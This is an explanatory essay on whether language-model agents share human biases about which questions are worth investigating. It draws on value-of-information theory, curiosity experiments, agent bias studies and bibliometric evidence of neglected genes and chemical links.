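# Do language-model agents inherit human biases about which questions are worth investigating?

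## Interest, the value of information, and what inheritance would mean

People often pursue questions that feel interesting over questions whose answers would help them most. A language-model agent uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching, running code or asking questions. Language models learn from human writing and ratings, so agents may share this tendency. That would have mattered little when agents only answered questions people gave them, but some agents now choose their own.

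In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) left the choice of question almost entirely to an off-the-shelf coding agent. The agent's instructions stated that the human would not specify the content of the research. They named no field or topic, and gave only a hint toward societal problems that someone could study with open data. Over five runs, the agent wrote 77 candidate questions, took 33 to 72 minutes each time to settle on one, and produced five finished papers. Four of the papers used satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a year of satellite observations of a patch of ground. One of these four was about whether the embeddings help to match wetlands that have similar water regimes.

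It is hard to tell from the outside whether that was a good use of five research projects. Fujimura's procedure requires the agent to state, for each possible answer, which decision would change and in which direction, and to discard any question that fails this check. But the agent applied the check to its own ideas, and nothing enforced it. The agent then chose among the surviving candidates by adding up scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. Only impact is close to usefulness. Novelty and unpredictability are closer to what makes a question interesting to read about, and they were already in the agent's instructions. So human taste can enter an agent's agenda through the prompt as well as through training, which makes the effect of training harder to isolate.

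### How a language model becomes an agent

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a language model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. The model improves by imitating what people wrote, including what they wrote about which questions are fascinating and which are dull.

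Developers then tune the model on human judgements. They train it on sample instructions paired with good responses, and they ask people to choose the better of two responses. They often use those choices to build a reward model, a second network that predicts which response a person would prefer, and adjust the language model until its responses score well. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points to both pretraining and tuning as stages where human data shapes an agent.

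Many models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, describe a project that trained a literature-search agent this way on 54,907 question-and-answer pairs, rewarding it whenever its answer exactly matched the stored one. No human rater decides which attempts succeed, although people may well have chosen the problems. The method needs a check that someone can write down, and choosing a research question has no such check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, similarly point out that an agent has no fixed score to optimize when it picks candidate hypotheses or decides what evidence would settle a question.

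The trained model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model writes an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Fujimura's agent had web search, a laptop for computation and twelve hours per draft. Any of the training stages could in principle pass on a human taste in questions or remove it.

### What an answer is worth

Calling a choice of question a mistake requires a standard. The main one is value of information, which is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learns the answer to a question before deciding. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set it out in 1966. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the idea further back, to the statistician David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

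Write *a* for an action, *θ* for the unknown fact, *y* for the answer that an investigation returns, and *u(a, θ)* for the payoff. Then

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

In the left term, the person learns the answer before picking the best action, while in the right term they pick now and get the average result. The difference can't be negative, because the person can always ignore the answer. It leaves out the cost of asking, which must be subtracted afterwards. If the answer reveals *θ* completely, the difference is called the expected value of perfect information. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* describes how ecologists use it to design monitoring programmes and to work out which uncertainties about a species matter most.

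The statistician Dennis Lindley had proposed a different measure in 1956. Expected information gain is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty, whether or not any decision depends on it. It uses Shannon's entropy *H*, which is largest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain:

$$\text{EIG} = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta\mid y)\big]$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and learning the result of one fair coin toss gives one bit. The formula does not include payoffs. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes Lindley's measure as suited to cases where the purpose is simply to gain knowledge.

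An answer's value to a decision can differ from the amount of uncertainty it resolves. Suppose option A pays 50 and option B is equally likely to pay 80 or 10. B pays 45 on average, so someone choosing blind should take A. If they can learn B's payoff first, they take B when it pays 80 and A when B pays 10, for an average of (80 + 50) / 2 = 65. Learning B's payoff resolves 1 bit of uncertainty and is worth 65 − 50 = 15. Learning which of eight equally likely species left a certain fossil resolves 3 bits but is worth 0 to this decision, because it doesn't change the odds on B.

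The value of information depends on the decision as well as on the fact. If A paid 85, B's payoff would be as uncertain as before, but learning it would be worth nothing because A would pay more either way. Weak evidence can be worthless for a similar reason. A tip about B that is right 80% of the time carries only about 0.28 bits but is worth 8. A tip that is right 55% of the time still carries a little information but is worth 0, because even after a favourable tip B's average payoff is only 48.5, less than A's, so the person takes A whatever the tip.

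The difference between the measures doesn't make people who seek information irrational. In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) give an argument that José Bernardo published in 1979. Suppose the decision is what probability to report for each possibility, and the report is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The value of information then equals the expected information gain. So a person or an agent that wants knowledge for its own sake is right to maximise information gain, but one that has to choose between A and B is wrong to do so. Researchers who call a choice of question biased therefore have to state which of these goals their experiment set.

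Interest is separate from both measures. It is how strongly someone feels drawn to a question, and researchers measure it in people through ratings, choices, or how much they will pay or how long they will wait for an answer. Researchers can also collect ratings and choices from an agent, while leaving open whether it feels anything. Interest often tracks usefulness, but experiments on curiosity have found that people also pay for non-instrumental information, meaning information that cannot change any decision they face. Misallocation is spending effort on questions out of proportion to their value. A person who faces the A-or-B choice and can ask only one question misallocates that question if they ask about the fossil because fossils are more fun.

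### Why basic research is harder to score

The value of information can be calculated when someone can list the options and their payoffs. Health economists often can, because a health service has to pick a policy and the uncertain inputs are things like how well a treatment works. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* sets out measures of the value of learning one input, learning all of them, and collecting a dataset of a particular size.

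Basic research has no such list. The fossil is worth 0 to the person choosing between A and B, but it might be worth a good deal to a museum deciding whether to buy it or a geologist using it to date a layer of rock. If the payoffs add up, each extra decision that depends on the same fact can increase the fact's value and never reduces it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies this kind of combination, in which a person makes one choice in each of two problems and receives the sum of the payoffs. The value of a basic finding is then the sum of its value to every decision it will ever affect, and most of those decisions don't exist yet.

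The options can be as hard to foresee as the uses. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *value of information four examples* argued that the analysis assumes a complete model of the situation, while in choosing a career, specifying the options is probably harder than picking among them. It is also hard to quantify the value of more research before doing any.

A scientist or an agent can defend nearly any question by saying that it might matter some day, and sometimes that will be true. Because a question's value is hard to know in advance, studies of research questions usually rely on substitutes such as citation counts or expert ratings. Trehan and Chopra object that citations partly reflect how visible an author or laboratory is. If expert ratings are the standard, an agent with exactly the experts' biases would get a perfect score. The cleanest evidence on misallocation therefore comes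 from artificial tasks where the experimenter set the payoffs, although these tasks resemble research the least.

### Three tests for inheritance

A bias counts as inherited here if an agent shares it with people because it learned from human text or human ratings. Showing inheritance requires evidence that people depart from a stated standard of value, that agents depart from it in the same direction, and that the agents' departure comes from human data rather than from the task, the instructions or how networks learn in general.

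GX-Chen and colleagues provide much of the needed evidence, but for a related bias. They used a game from developmental psychology in which some objects switch on a machine. Under one rule, any one of these objects is enough (an OR rule), and under the other, all of them are needed together (an AND rule). The game has an explicit standard for comparison, since a program that chooses each step by expected information gain identifies the objects and the rule every time. Human adults lean toward OR even when the evidence suggests AND, while four-year-olds don't. Most of the language models leaned toward OR as the adults did. This meets the requirements about people and about direction, at least for how the models interpret evidence. It is weaker evidence about how they choose what to test, because the study compared those choices only with children's.

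GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned their bias toward OR rules from text that adults wrote. That is plausible, but the models' resemblance to adults isn't enough to show it. If OR rules are more common in the world, any decent learner might come to expect them, even without learning the bias from people.

Finding the cause of the biases requires changing the training and measuring the effect. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models and two sets of tuning data, trained all four combinations with three random seeds each, and tested the results for 32 cognitive biases, such as framing and anchoring. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data. On a measure of how tightly the models clustered, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by tuning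 data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. This is good evidence about which training stage produces the biases, although the models were small and are now old. It is weaker evidence about whether human text is the source, because the two pretrained models also differed in architecture, and nobody trained a version on text with the human biases removed.

Human data can also produce a bias that people don't have. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told models about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People chose the larger amount, so their preference shows no bias toward Tenits, but the models still favoured Tenits afterwards. The reports were in the prompt, not the training data, so this is only a hint of what pretraining might do. If the effect carries over, an agent could learn a biased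 preference for some questions from an accurate record of people choosing sensibly. That bias would come from human data but wouldn't be inherited, because the people didn't have it.

How often agents and people pick the same questions is poor evidence of either bias or good judgement. A person and an agent who both ask about B's payoff before choosing between A and B agree because they are both right, not because they share a bias. Agreement can also occur without judgement. Trehan and Chopra gave eight models 80 pairs of possible next steps for machine-learning projects, with one step recommended by the project's own authors and the other borrowed from a similar paper. The models consistently chose the authors' step in 45% to 67.5% of pairs. Simply picking the option that looked more like the project description would have matched the authors' choice in 80%. Trehan and Chopra don't treat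 the authors' choices as correct, which seems right because researchers have biases too, and ten people who tried some of the same pairs chose the other option about 39% of the time.

An agent can also disagree with human researchers without having better judgment. In one of Fujimura's development runs, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. These topics matched the kinds of limits that the instructions had placed on the run, and Fujimura thinks the agent was drawing its topics from its own working conditions. Few human scientists would choose topics that way, and it is hard to see it as an improvement. The satellite papers are more ambiguous. The instructions required a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check them against, and few technologies qualify. A person working under the same rules might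 also have chosen satellite embeddings, but Fujimura's study had no human researchers for comparison.

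## What makes information interesting to people, and when interest departs from value

To check whether agents share human tastes in questions, researchers need to know what those tastes are. Psychologists have mostly studied these tastes with small questions, such as trivia and the results of lotteries, because an experimenter can control what the answers are worth. They know less about what draws people to research questions.

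### What raises interest

*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when a person notices a gap in their knowledge. This would explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, and why the answer often disappoints. It also predicts that a little knowledge makes people more curious, because someone who has never heard of a subject doesn't notice a gap. Their curiosity should fall again once they know nearly everything about it.

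Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), tested this prediction on 19 students at the California Institute of Technology. Each student lay in a brain scanner, read 40 trivia questions, silently guessed the answers, and rated their curiosity and their confidence in each guess. Curiosity was highest at middling confidence. The curve that fitted the ratings was

$$\text{curiosity} = -0.49 - 0.39P + 4.77P(1-P)$$

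Here *P* is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and curiosity is measured in standard deviations of the student's own ratings. The curve starts about 0.5 below the student's average at zero confidence, peaks about 0.5 above it at a confidence of 0.46, and falls to almost 0.9 below it when the student is certain. Questions that made students more curious also produced more activity in the caudate, a part of the brain involved in anticipating rewards.

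People can rate their curiosity without giving anything up, so Kang and colleagues also made students give up tokens or time to get answers. Ten students had 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions, and another 20 had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for each answer or skip it. Both groups gave up more for answers they were more curious about. The second group waited 3.7 seconds longer for each extra unit of curiosity.

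If curiosity tracked expected information gain, it would not peak at middling confidence. Suppose the question is which of 64 cities hosted an event. A person torn between two cities has 1 bit to gain from the answer and a person with no idea has 6 bits, yet the first is likely to be more curious. The term *P*(1 − *P*) measures uncertainty about whether one's guess is right, so people may partly be curious about whether they guessed correctly. The drop in curiosity at low confidence may be less reliable than the drop at high confidence. *The limits of curiosity?* reports that curiosity was high at both low and medium confidence in one's knowledge.

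Novelty can attract people who know nothing about a subject. In an early experiment by Smock and Holt, toddlers played longer with new toys than with familiar ones. But Spitzer, Janz and colleagues (2023), in *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*, point out that learning about something new isn't always useful, and that people sometimes prefer what they know. Moderate complexity seems to interest people most. Infants pay more attention to material of middling difficulty, and adults find it more aesthetically pleasing. Buyalskaya and Camerer, in *The neuroeconomics of epistemic curiosity*, describe a "Goldilocks pattern" in curiosity across the stages of life.

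A preference for moderate difficulty could come from a preference for making progress. Learning progress is the rate at which someone's performance improves with practice. It is low for a task they have mastered and for a task nobody can learn, so a learner who seeks progress will avoid both. A learner drawn to whatever they do worst at can get stuck on pure noise.

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, asked 382 people to guess which of two foods each cartoon monster liked. The monsters came from four families. The food depended on one feature in the easiest family and on a combination of two in the hardest learnable family. In another family it was random. After 15 practice guesses on each family, participants made 250 more, choosing the family each time. The models that best predicted their choices included learning progress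 as a factor.

Even so, many people spent a lot of time on the random family. The experimenters told about half the participants to learn as much as they could for a test, and this group made 37% of its guesses on the random family, when an even split would have been 25%. The others, who could choose freely, made 23% of their guesses there and preferred the easiest family. The first group's choice wasn't clearly a mistake, because a random task and a very hard one look alike for a while. That group also finished with slightly better average accuracy, 79% against 76%. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), found further evidence that progress matters. Their participants tended to stay with a sequence of events while they were getting better at predicting it, and both expected progress and novelty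 influenced what they chose next.

Curiosity also depends on whether people expect good or bad news. In *Curiosity or savouring?*, van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021) showed people a vase of 20 red and blue marbles, with a sum of money attached to each colour, and asked how curious they were about which marble the computer would draw. They told participants that they would gain or lose the money whether or not they saw the result. In three experiments with 33 or 34 people each, curiosity rose with the spread of the possible outcomes for both gains and losses, and it was higher for gains. The gap between gains and losses was largest in the second experiment, where the average rating on a four-point scale was 2.99 for gains and 2.29 for losses.

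These experiments all concern single facts or simple rules. The sociologist Murray Davis's essay *That's Interesting!* (1971) is about theories, which makes it more relevant to research. Davis argued that a theory interests people when it denies something they had assumed. One of his examples is Émile Durkheim's theory of suicide, which used features of society to explain differences in the rate of what seems a purely individual act. According to Davis, people find a theory obvious if it confirms their assumptions, irrelevant if it has no bearing on them, and absurd if it denies too many of them.

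Davis drew this from famous social theories, not from an experiment, so it may describe what makes a theory famous better than what makes a question attractive. Surprise is also connected to value, because an answer everyone expects usually won't change what anyone does. But a question's value also depends on how likely the surprising answer is and how much would change if it were true. For example, checking whether a common drug works as well as doctors assume may be dull but very valuable.

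### How much weight people give to usefulness

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, measured usefulness alongside two other motives. In their model, a person who is deciding whether they want a piece of information estimates how useful it will be, how it will make them feel, and how often they think about the topic. They then add the estimates together, giving each its own weight:

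$$\text{desire to know} = \beta_1 U + \beta_2\,(F_{\text{know}} - F_{\text{never know}}) + \beta_3 T$$

*U* is the rated usefulness of the information, the two *F* terms are how the person expects to feel if they learn it and if they never do, and *T* is how often they think about the topic. A negative value means the person would rather not know.

Kelly and Sharot ran five studies with 543 people in total. In three, participants imagined that friends and family had rated them on traits such as "intelligent" or "unreliable", and the information was those ratings. Another study offered financial facts, such as the unemployment rate in Europe, and another offered facts about the participant's own genes, such as whether they carried one that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In each study, participants first rated how much they wanted each of 40 pieces of information, then rated each piece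 on the three motives. The table gives the weights from the first four studies, two of which Kelly and Sharot repeated three weeks later with new items.

| Topic | People | Usefulness | Feeling | Frequency of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal traits, first study | 80 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Personal traits, second study | 176 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Second study, three weeks later | 124 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
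| Finance | 122 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Finance, three weeks later | 82 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Health | 116 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A weight of 0.27 means that one more point of usefulness, on a seven-point scale, goes with 0.27 more points of wanting to know. Usefulness mattered at least twice as much for finance and health as for personal traits, which makes sense because people can act on much financial and health information. But the other two motives still predicted what people wanted to know after the model accounted for usefulness. In the repeat of the second study, a model without usefulness even did better on one of the two measures that Kelly and Sharot used to compare models. They advise against reading much into this, since the full model did better in all their other comparisons.

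People also differed a lot. Kelly and Sharot called a motive dominant if its weight was at least 1.25 times that of every other motive. Usefulness was dominant for 20% of people in the first study of traits, 43% in the first round on finance and 58% in the study of health. Comparing an agent with "the human pattern" therefore means comparing it with an average that may describe few individuals.

The model describes what people believe about the value of information, which may differ from its actual value. The information was imaginary, and participants rated its usefulness after stating whether they wanted it, so some may have chosen ratings to justify their earlier answers. How often people think about a topic is also an ambiguous measure. They may think about it often because it matters to them, in which case seeking information about it could be sensible.

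### Answers that cannot change a decision

Interest departs from value more clearly in problems where the experimenter fixed how an answer could affect a decision. In *Heuristics and Biases in Diagnostic Reasoning* (1988), Jonathan Baron, Jane Beattie and John Hershey described a patient who has an 80% chance of having an invented disease called globoma, and otherwise has popitis or flapemia. Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. A scan is always positive for popitis, always negative for flapemia, and equally likely to be either for globoma. Many participants thought a doctor should do the scan, even though globoma would still be the most likely disease, and so the one to treat, whatever the result.

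The scan can't affect the treatment. Suppose that of 100 such patients, 80 have globoma and 10 have each of the other diseases. The scan is positive for 50 patients, and 40 of these have globoma. The chance of globoma is therefore still 80% after a positive result, and it is the same after a negative one, so the doctor should treat globoma either way. The scan does provide 0.2 bits of information, because it rules out one of the rarer diseases. A real doctor might use that to choose a second treatment if the first one failed, but that wasn't part of the problem.

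Seeking useless information can also change the decision that follows. In *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information* (1998), Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir asked people to act as loan officers and consider an otherwise strong applicant who had an unpaid debt. One group learned that the debt was $5,000, and 71% rejected the application. Another group learned that reports conflicted over whether it was $5,000 or $25,000, and that they could wait a day to find out. Most waited and then learned that it was $5,000. Only 21% of this group rejected the application.

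The two groups ended up with the same facts about the applicant. If $5,000 was enough for most people to reject the application, $25,000 would have been too, so there was no need to wait. Bastardi and Shafir's explanation is that people who have waited for a fact treat their decision as depending on it. Another possibility is that $5,000 looks small to anyone who has just considered $25,000. An experiment to separate these explanations needs a group that sees both figures but doesn't have to wait for the right one.

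People also underestimate how strongly useless information attracts them. Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023), in *Metacognition of curiosity*, had 243 people play a card game in which a heart won 50 or 100 points. Players could look at a card early, sometimes by giving up 10 or 20 points, but this changed neither the card nor the length of the round. Before each block of eight cards, most players predicted how often they would look early; in one of the five experiments, they predicted this for someone similar to them. On average, the predictions were 6.58 percentage points too low, and they stayed too low despite many blocks of experience.

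In another experiment with 336 people, players who made no prediction turned cards over early more often than players who did. So asking for a prediction may restrain people a little, and the true underestimate may be larger. But the stakes were low, since players didn't know how much money a point was worth and all received the same small bonus.

The price of an answer, or the effort it takes, seems to affect what people do more than how curious they feel. Players in the card game paid less often as the price went up, but *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that the effort people expected an answer to take had no effect on their curiosity about it. If that holds more widely, people who choose questions by how curious they feel will pick too many that take a lot of money or effort to answer.

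Other features can raise interest without making an answer more useful. *The demand for and avoidance of information* reports that people sought information more when it seemed important, even if it couldn't help with a decision, and when something had recently drawn their attention to the gap in their knowledge. In *Choice Boosts Curiosity*, participants were more curious about a lottery's outcome when they had picked the lottery themselves than when the experimenters had assigned it. Researchers might similarly find their own questions more interesting than equally good ones from colleagues, although the experiment didn't involve choosing research questions.

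### Unwelcome answers and favourable tests

People also pass up information that could help them. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that many people already in medical care skip HIV tests, even when the tests are free and take no extra effort. Because HIV is treatable, the result could change what a patient does next. Kelly and Sharot cite a survey in which only about half of people wanted to know whether they had a genetic predisposition to cancer.

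Van Lieshout and colleagues found a milder version of this in a fourth experiment with marbles, where 34 people could wait an extra 3 to 6 seconds to see each result. They waited on 45.4% of trials, although the result was useless and waiting made the session longer for the same base pay. They were more willing to wait when possible gains were larger and less willing when possible losses were larger.

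Avoiding bad news isn't always a mistake. A frightening diagnosis can distress people even if they ignore it when making decisions. If that distress counts as a harm and no treatment exists, refusing the test may be reasonable. The case for calling avoidance a mistake is strongest when the person could act on the answer and would later wish they had known.

Once people have chosen a question, they also tend to test their guesses about the answer with examples that fit those guesses. In an experiment Peter Wason published in 1960, participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and tried to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The experimenter told them whether each set fitted. People tended to guess a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and then test sets that followed it, such as 8, 10, 12. These sets always fitted, because the real rule was any three numbers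 in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

Many psychologists took this as evidence that people look for confirmation and avoid finding out that they are wrong. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha disagreed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They called the habit a positive test strategy, meaning that people test cases where their hypothesis predicts something will happen. They argued that such a test is often the best way to find a mistake. Wason's task is unusual because every set that fits the participant's guess also fits the true rule.

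A different example shows why positive testing often works. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 compounds kill a certain bacterium, and a chemist's hypothesis picks out 20 compounds, 10 of them correctly. Testing one of those 20 has a 50% chance of revealing a mistake in the hypothesis. Testing one of the other 980 has only about a 1% chance, because just 10 of them kill the bacterium. Positive testing is therefore a bias only in some situations, and people seem to use it without checking whether they are in one.

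### The case that people mostly seek useful information

Laboratory tasks with useless answers may give a misleading picture of curiosity, because most questions in ordinary life have some use. Abir, Marvin and colleagues (2022), in *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking during the early phase*, studied 5,376 people in the United States during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants saw questions about the virus, household tips and trivia. For each one they could wait 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds for the answer, or skip it. The task always lasted 300 seconds, so waiting for one answer left less time for the others.

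People who were more worried about COVID-19 waited more often for answers about it, compared with other answers, and rated those answers more useful. Rated usefulness also predicted which trivia answers people waited for, and the link was weaker for household tips. Participants rated the usefulness of questions they hadn't seen in the waiting task, so they couldn't have been justifying their own choices, an advantage over Kelly and Sharot's design.

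Abir and colleagues conclude that people generally pursue useful information, even when choosing trivia. Their study is good evidence that curiosity and perceived usefulness go together. It doesn't show that the trivia was useful, because people may rate a question as useful partly because it interests them. It also can't show that people spent the right amount of time on each answer. Perceived usefulness accounted for about 22% of the link between worry and the preference for COVID-19 answers, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 50%.

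The same study offers an explanation for why people seek useless answers in the laboratory. Working out what each answer is worth takes effort, so people may rely on how valuable answers have been on average. Suppose an answer costs 1 and answers have been worth 3 on average. A person who can't tell in advance which ones will be useful does better by getting them all than by getting none. But they lose 1 each time they pay for a useless answer, such as an early look at a lottery result.

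Two findings fit this explanation. Participants were more likely to wait for the next answer when the previous one had been more satisfying than they expected. Those who were more worried about COVID-19 also waited more for answers unrelated to it. Abir and colleagues accept that this spillover is not strictly rational, but they see it as a useful shortcut.

In an experiment described by Spitzer and colleagues, Rachit Dubey and Thomas Griffiths tested more directly whether people adjust their curiosity to what answers are worth. Participants rated 40 trivia questions, chose which answers to wait 10 seconds for, and then earned a small reward for each correct answer in a quiz on 10 of the questions. Before they knew about the quiz, participants showed the usual pattern of being most curious about questions they were moderately confident about. This peak moved when the payoffs changed. Participants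 who learned that every question was equally likely to be in the quiz mostly sought the answers they knew least about, while those who learned that the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about mostly sought answers they were moderately sure of. Being most curious at moderate confidence would be a sensible default if people are more likely to meet a topic again when they already know a little about it.

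Spitzer and colleagues then asked 43 people to rate how important it was to know each answer. They compared models using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better. The model with confidence alone scored 2,251, the model with importance alone scored 2,081, and the model with both scored 2,022. Importance also did better than confidence in a second experiment with questions about COVID-19. This supports the view that curiosity follows perceived value, but *The demand for and avoidance of information* found that importance attracts people even when the answer can't affect a decision.

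Following curiosity may still be a sound rule when nobody knows what an answer will be good for, as is normal in basic research. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, argue that boredom pushes people away from places with little to learn, while curiosity pulls them toward particular sources of information. Together these could build up knowledge that proves useful later. Robots and other artificial agents, which have no human tastes to copy, also learn more efficiently when designers reward them for learning progress, as Poli and colleagues note.

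The rule works less well when someone designs questions to be interesting. Buyalskaya and Camerer point out that people have used formulas for curiosity to write clickbait headlines. The rule also doesn't account for every gap between interest and value. A habit of gathering information could explain why Bastardi and Shafir's participants waited a day for a useless fact, but not why they then made a different decision.

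### Signatures to look for in an agent

Some of these patterns are sensible shortcuts, so an agent that shows them need not have inherited them. The most informative tests state the payoffs and vary one feature of the question at a time. Researchers could look for the following:

- The agent pays to see results that can't change any decision, and does so more often when the result is more uncertain.
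- It orders a test when every possible result leaves the same action best, even though its instructions state that only the outcome of the action counts.
- It makes a different decision when it has waited for a fact than when it has the same fact from the start.
- It prefers questions that it is about half sure of to questions it knows nothing about, and keeps this preference when the payoffs favour the unfamiliar ones.
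- It prefers a question that might overturn a common assumption to an equally valuable one that would probably confirm it.
- It looks up results that it expects to be good and skips checks that might show that its own work is wrong.
- It chooses topics that are common in its training text over rarer topics of equal value. This is the nearest equivalent to how often a person thinks about a topic.
- It favours a question that it proposed itself over an equally valuable one that someone else proposed.
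- It tests only cases that fit its hypothesis in tasks like Wason's, where those cases can't reveal the mistake.
- It keeps working on a random task after its results have stopped improving, although its instructions are to learn as much as possible.
- It searches more on unrelated topics when the stakes of one topic rise.
- It predicts that it will buy fewer useless answers than it goes on to buy.

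## How human scientists distribute their effort

The published record of science shows how people spend years of work and large grants, whereas curiosity experiments measure how they spend a few seconds or a few tokens. Language models also learn partly from this record. But misallocation is harder to identify in it than in an experiment, because no experimenter set the payoffs. The record also omits most of the questions that scientists considered and dropped, and many failed experiments. The evidence here comes from biology and chemistry, where genes and chemicals have standard names that a computer can count.

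### Genes that few people study

Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and biologists write mostly about a small share of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many papers each gene had from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological features. They trained a machine-learning model on 90% of the genes and tested it on the rest. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

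| Information given to the model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The 15 most useful features | 0.61 |
| All 430 features | 0.64 |
| All features, and the year of the first paper on the gene | 0.75 |
| All features, and the years of the first papers on related genes in other species | 0.81 |
| All features, and the number of papers on related genes in other species | 0.87 |

The 15 features include the gene's length, how much RNA it produces in various tissues, and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. Genes that were studied early also continued to attract attention. The 16% of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

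The importance of the most-studied genes only partly explains how much attention they get. Stoeger and colleagues used two genetic signs of importance. One is that people rarely carry broken copies of the gene, which suggests that losing it does harm. The other is that a genome-wide association study, which scans many people's DNA for variants associated with a trait, has linked the gene to one. The most-studied genes were three to five times more likely to show these signs, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes.

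That comparison is suggestive, but a gene either shows a sign of importance or doesn't, and nobody knows how much more a gene with the sign is worth studying. The signs also indicate how important a gene is, while a biologist choosing a project needs to know how much the next paper about it would add. Some genes already have more than ten thousand papers. One more might add very little, in which case the imbalance is worse than it looks, or it might add a lot because the earlier papers make its result easier to interpret. The genetic signs are therefore more useful for finding neglected genes than for deciding how much effort to move to them. One neglected gene is C1orf106, which has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. According to Stoeger and colleagues, nobody followed it up until shortly before their study, when an experiment showed that it helps regulate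 the junctions between cells.

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the point at which biologists drop understudied genes. They examined experiments that measure most of the genome at once, so the biologists didn't have to choose a gene in advance. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes changed their activity in at least one experiment. The titles and abstracts named 161 of these genes, which were much better studied than the rest. Later papers that cited the 148 studies named 692 genes, which were about as well studied as the 161.

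An abstract can't list thousands of genes, and 18,295 is nearly every protein-coding gene there is. Appearing once on such a list is very weak evidence that a gene matters, so most of these omissions were probably reasonable. The biologists' choice of which few genes to name is more telling, since they tended to pick ones that were already well known.

The same thing happened with COVID-19, which had no earlier literature of its own. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that early papers on the disease ignored genes that genome-wide experiments had flagged, unless biologists had already studied those genes more than others. The study looked only at research from early in the pandemic, when it was too soon to know how much each gene mattered to the disease.

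Some of the attention that genes receive does follow biology. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample from outside the top 10,000. The study measured how often evolution had changed each gene's protein, relative to how often it had changed the DNA without affecting the protein. A low ratio suggests that most changes to the protein do harm. The median was 0.077 for the most-studied genes and 0.131 for the sample. The most-studied genes were also much more active, with a median of 21.1 on a standard scale, compared with 5.5 for the sample.

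These properties are associated with both importance and convenience. A protein that evolution has barely changed probably does something essential, but mice or flies are also more likely to have a version of it that biologists can study. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) found that yeast biologists tended to study important subjects earlier, but also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation.

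### Safe and risky links between chemicals

Much research is about how things relate to each other rather than about items on a fixed list, such as genes. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, published in a sociology journal in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking any two that appeared in the same paper. For each year from 1983 to 2008, they counted how many of the links in new papers were already in the network.

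Known links made up 85.8% of the total, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network. These shares barely changed over 25 years, even though the number of possible new links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 by 2008.

The count exaggerates how repetitive the research was. A paper with a completely new finding about glucose and insulin would still count as repeating a known link, because the two already appear together in many papers. Most of the possible new links are also presumably worthless, since most pairs of chemicals are unrelated. Foster and colleagues accept this but still conclude that scientists weren't taking full advantage of the new opportunities. Being sure of that would require knowing how many of the extra links were promising.

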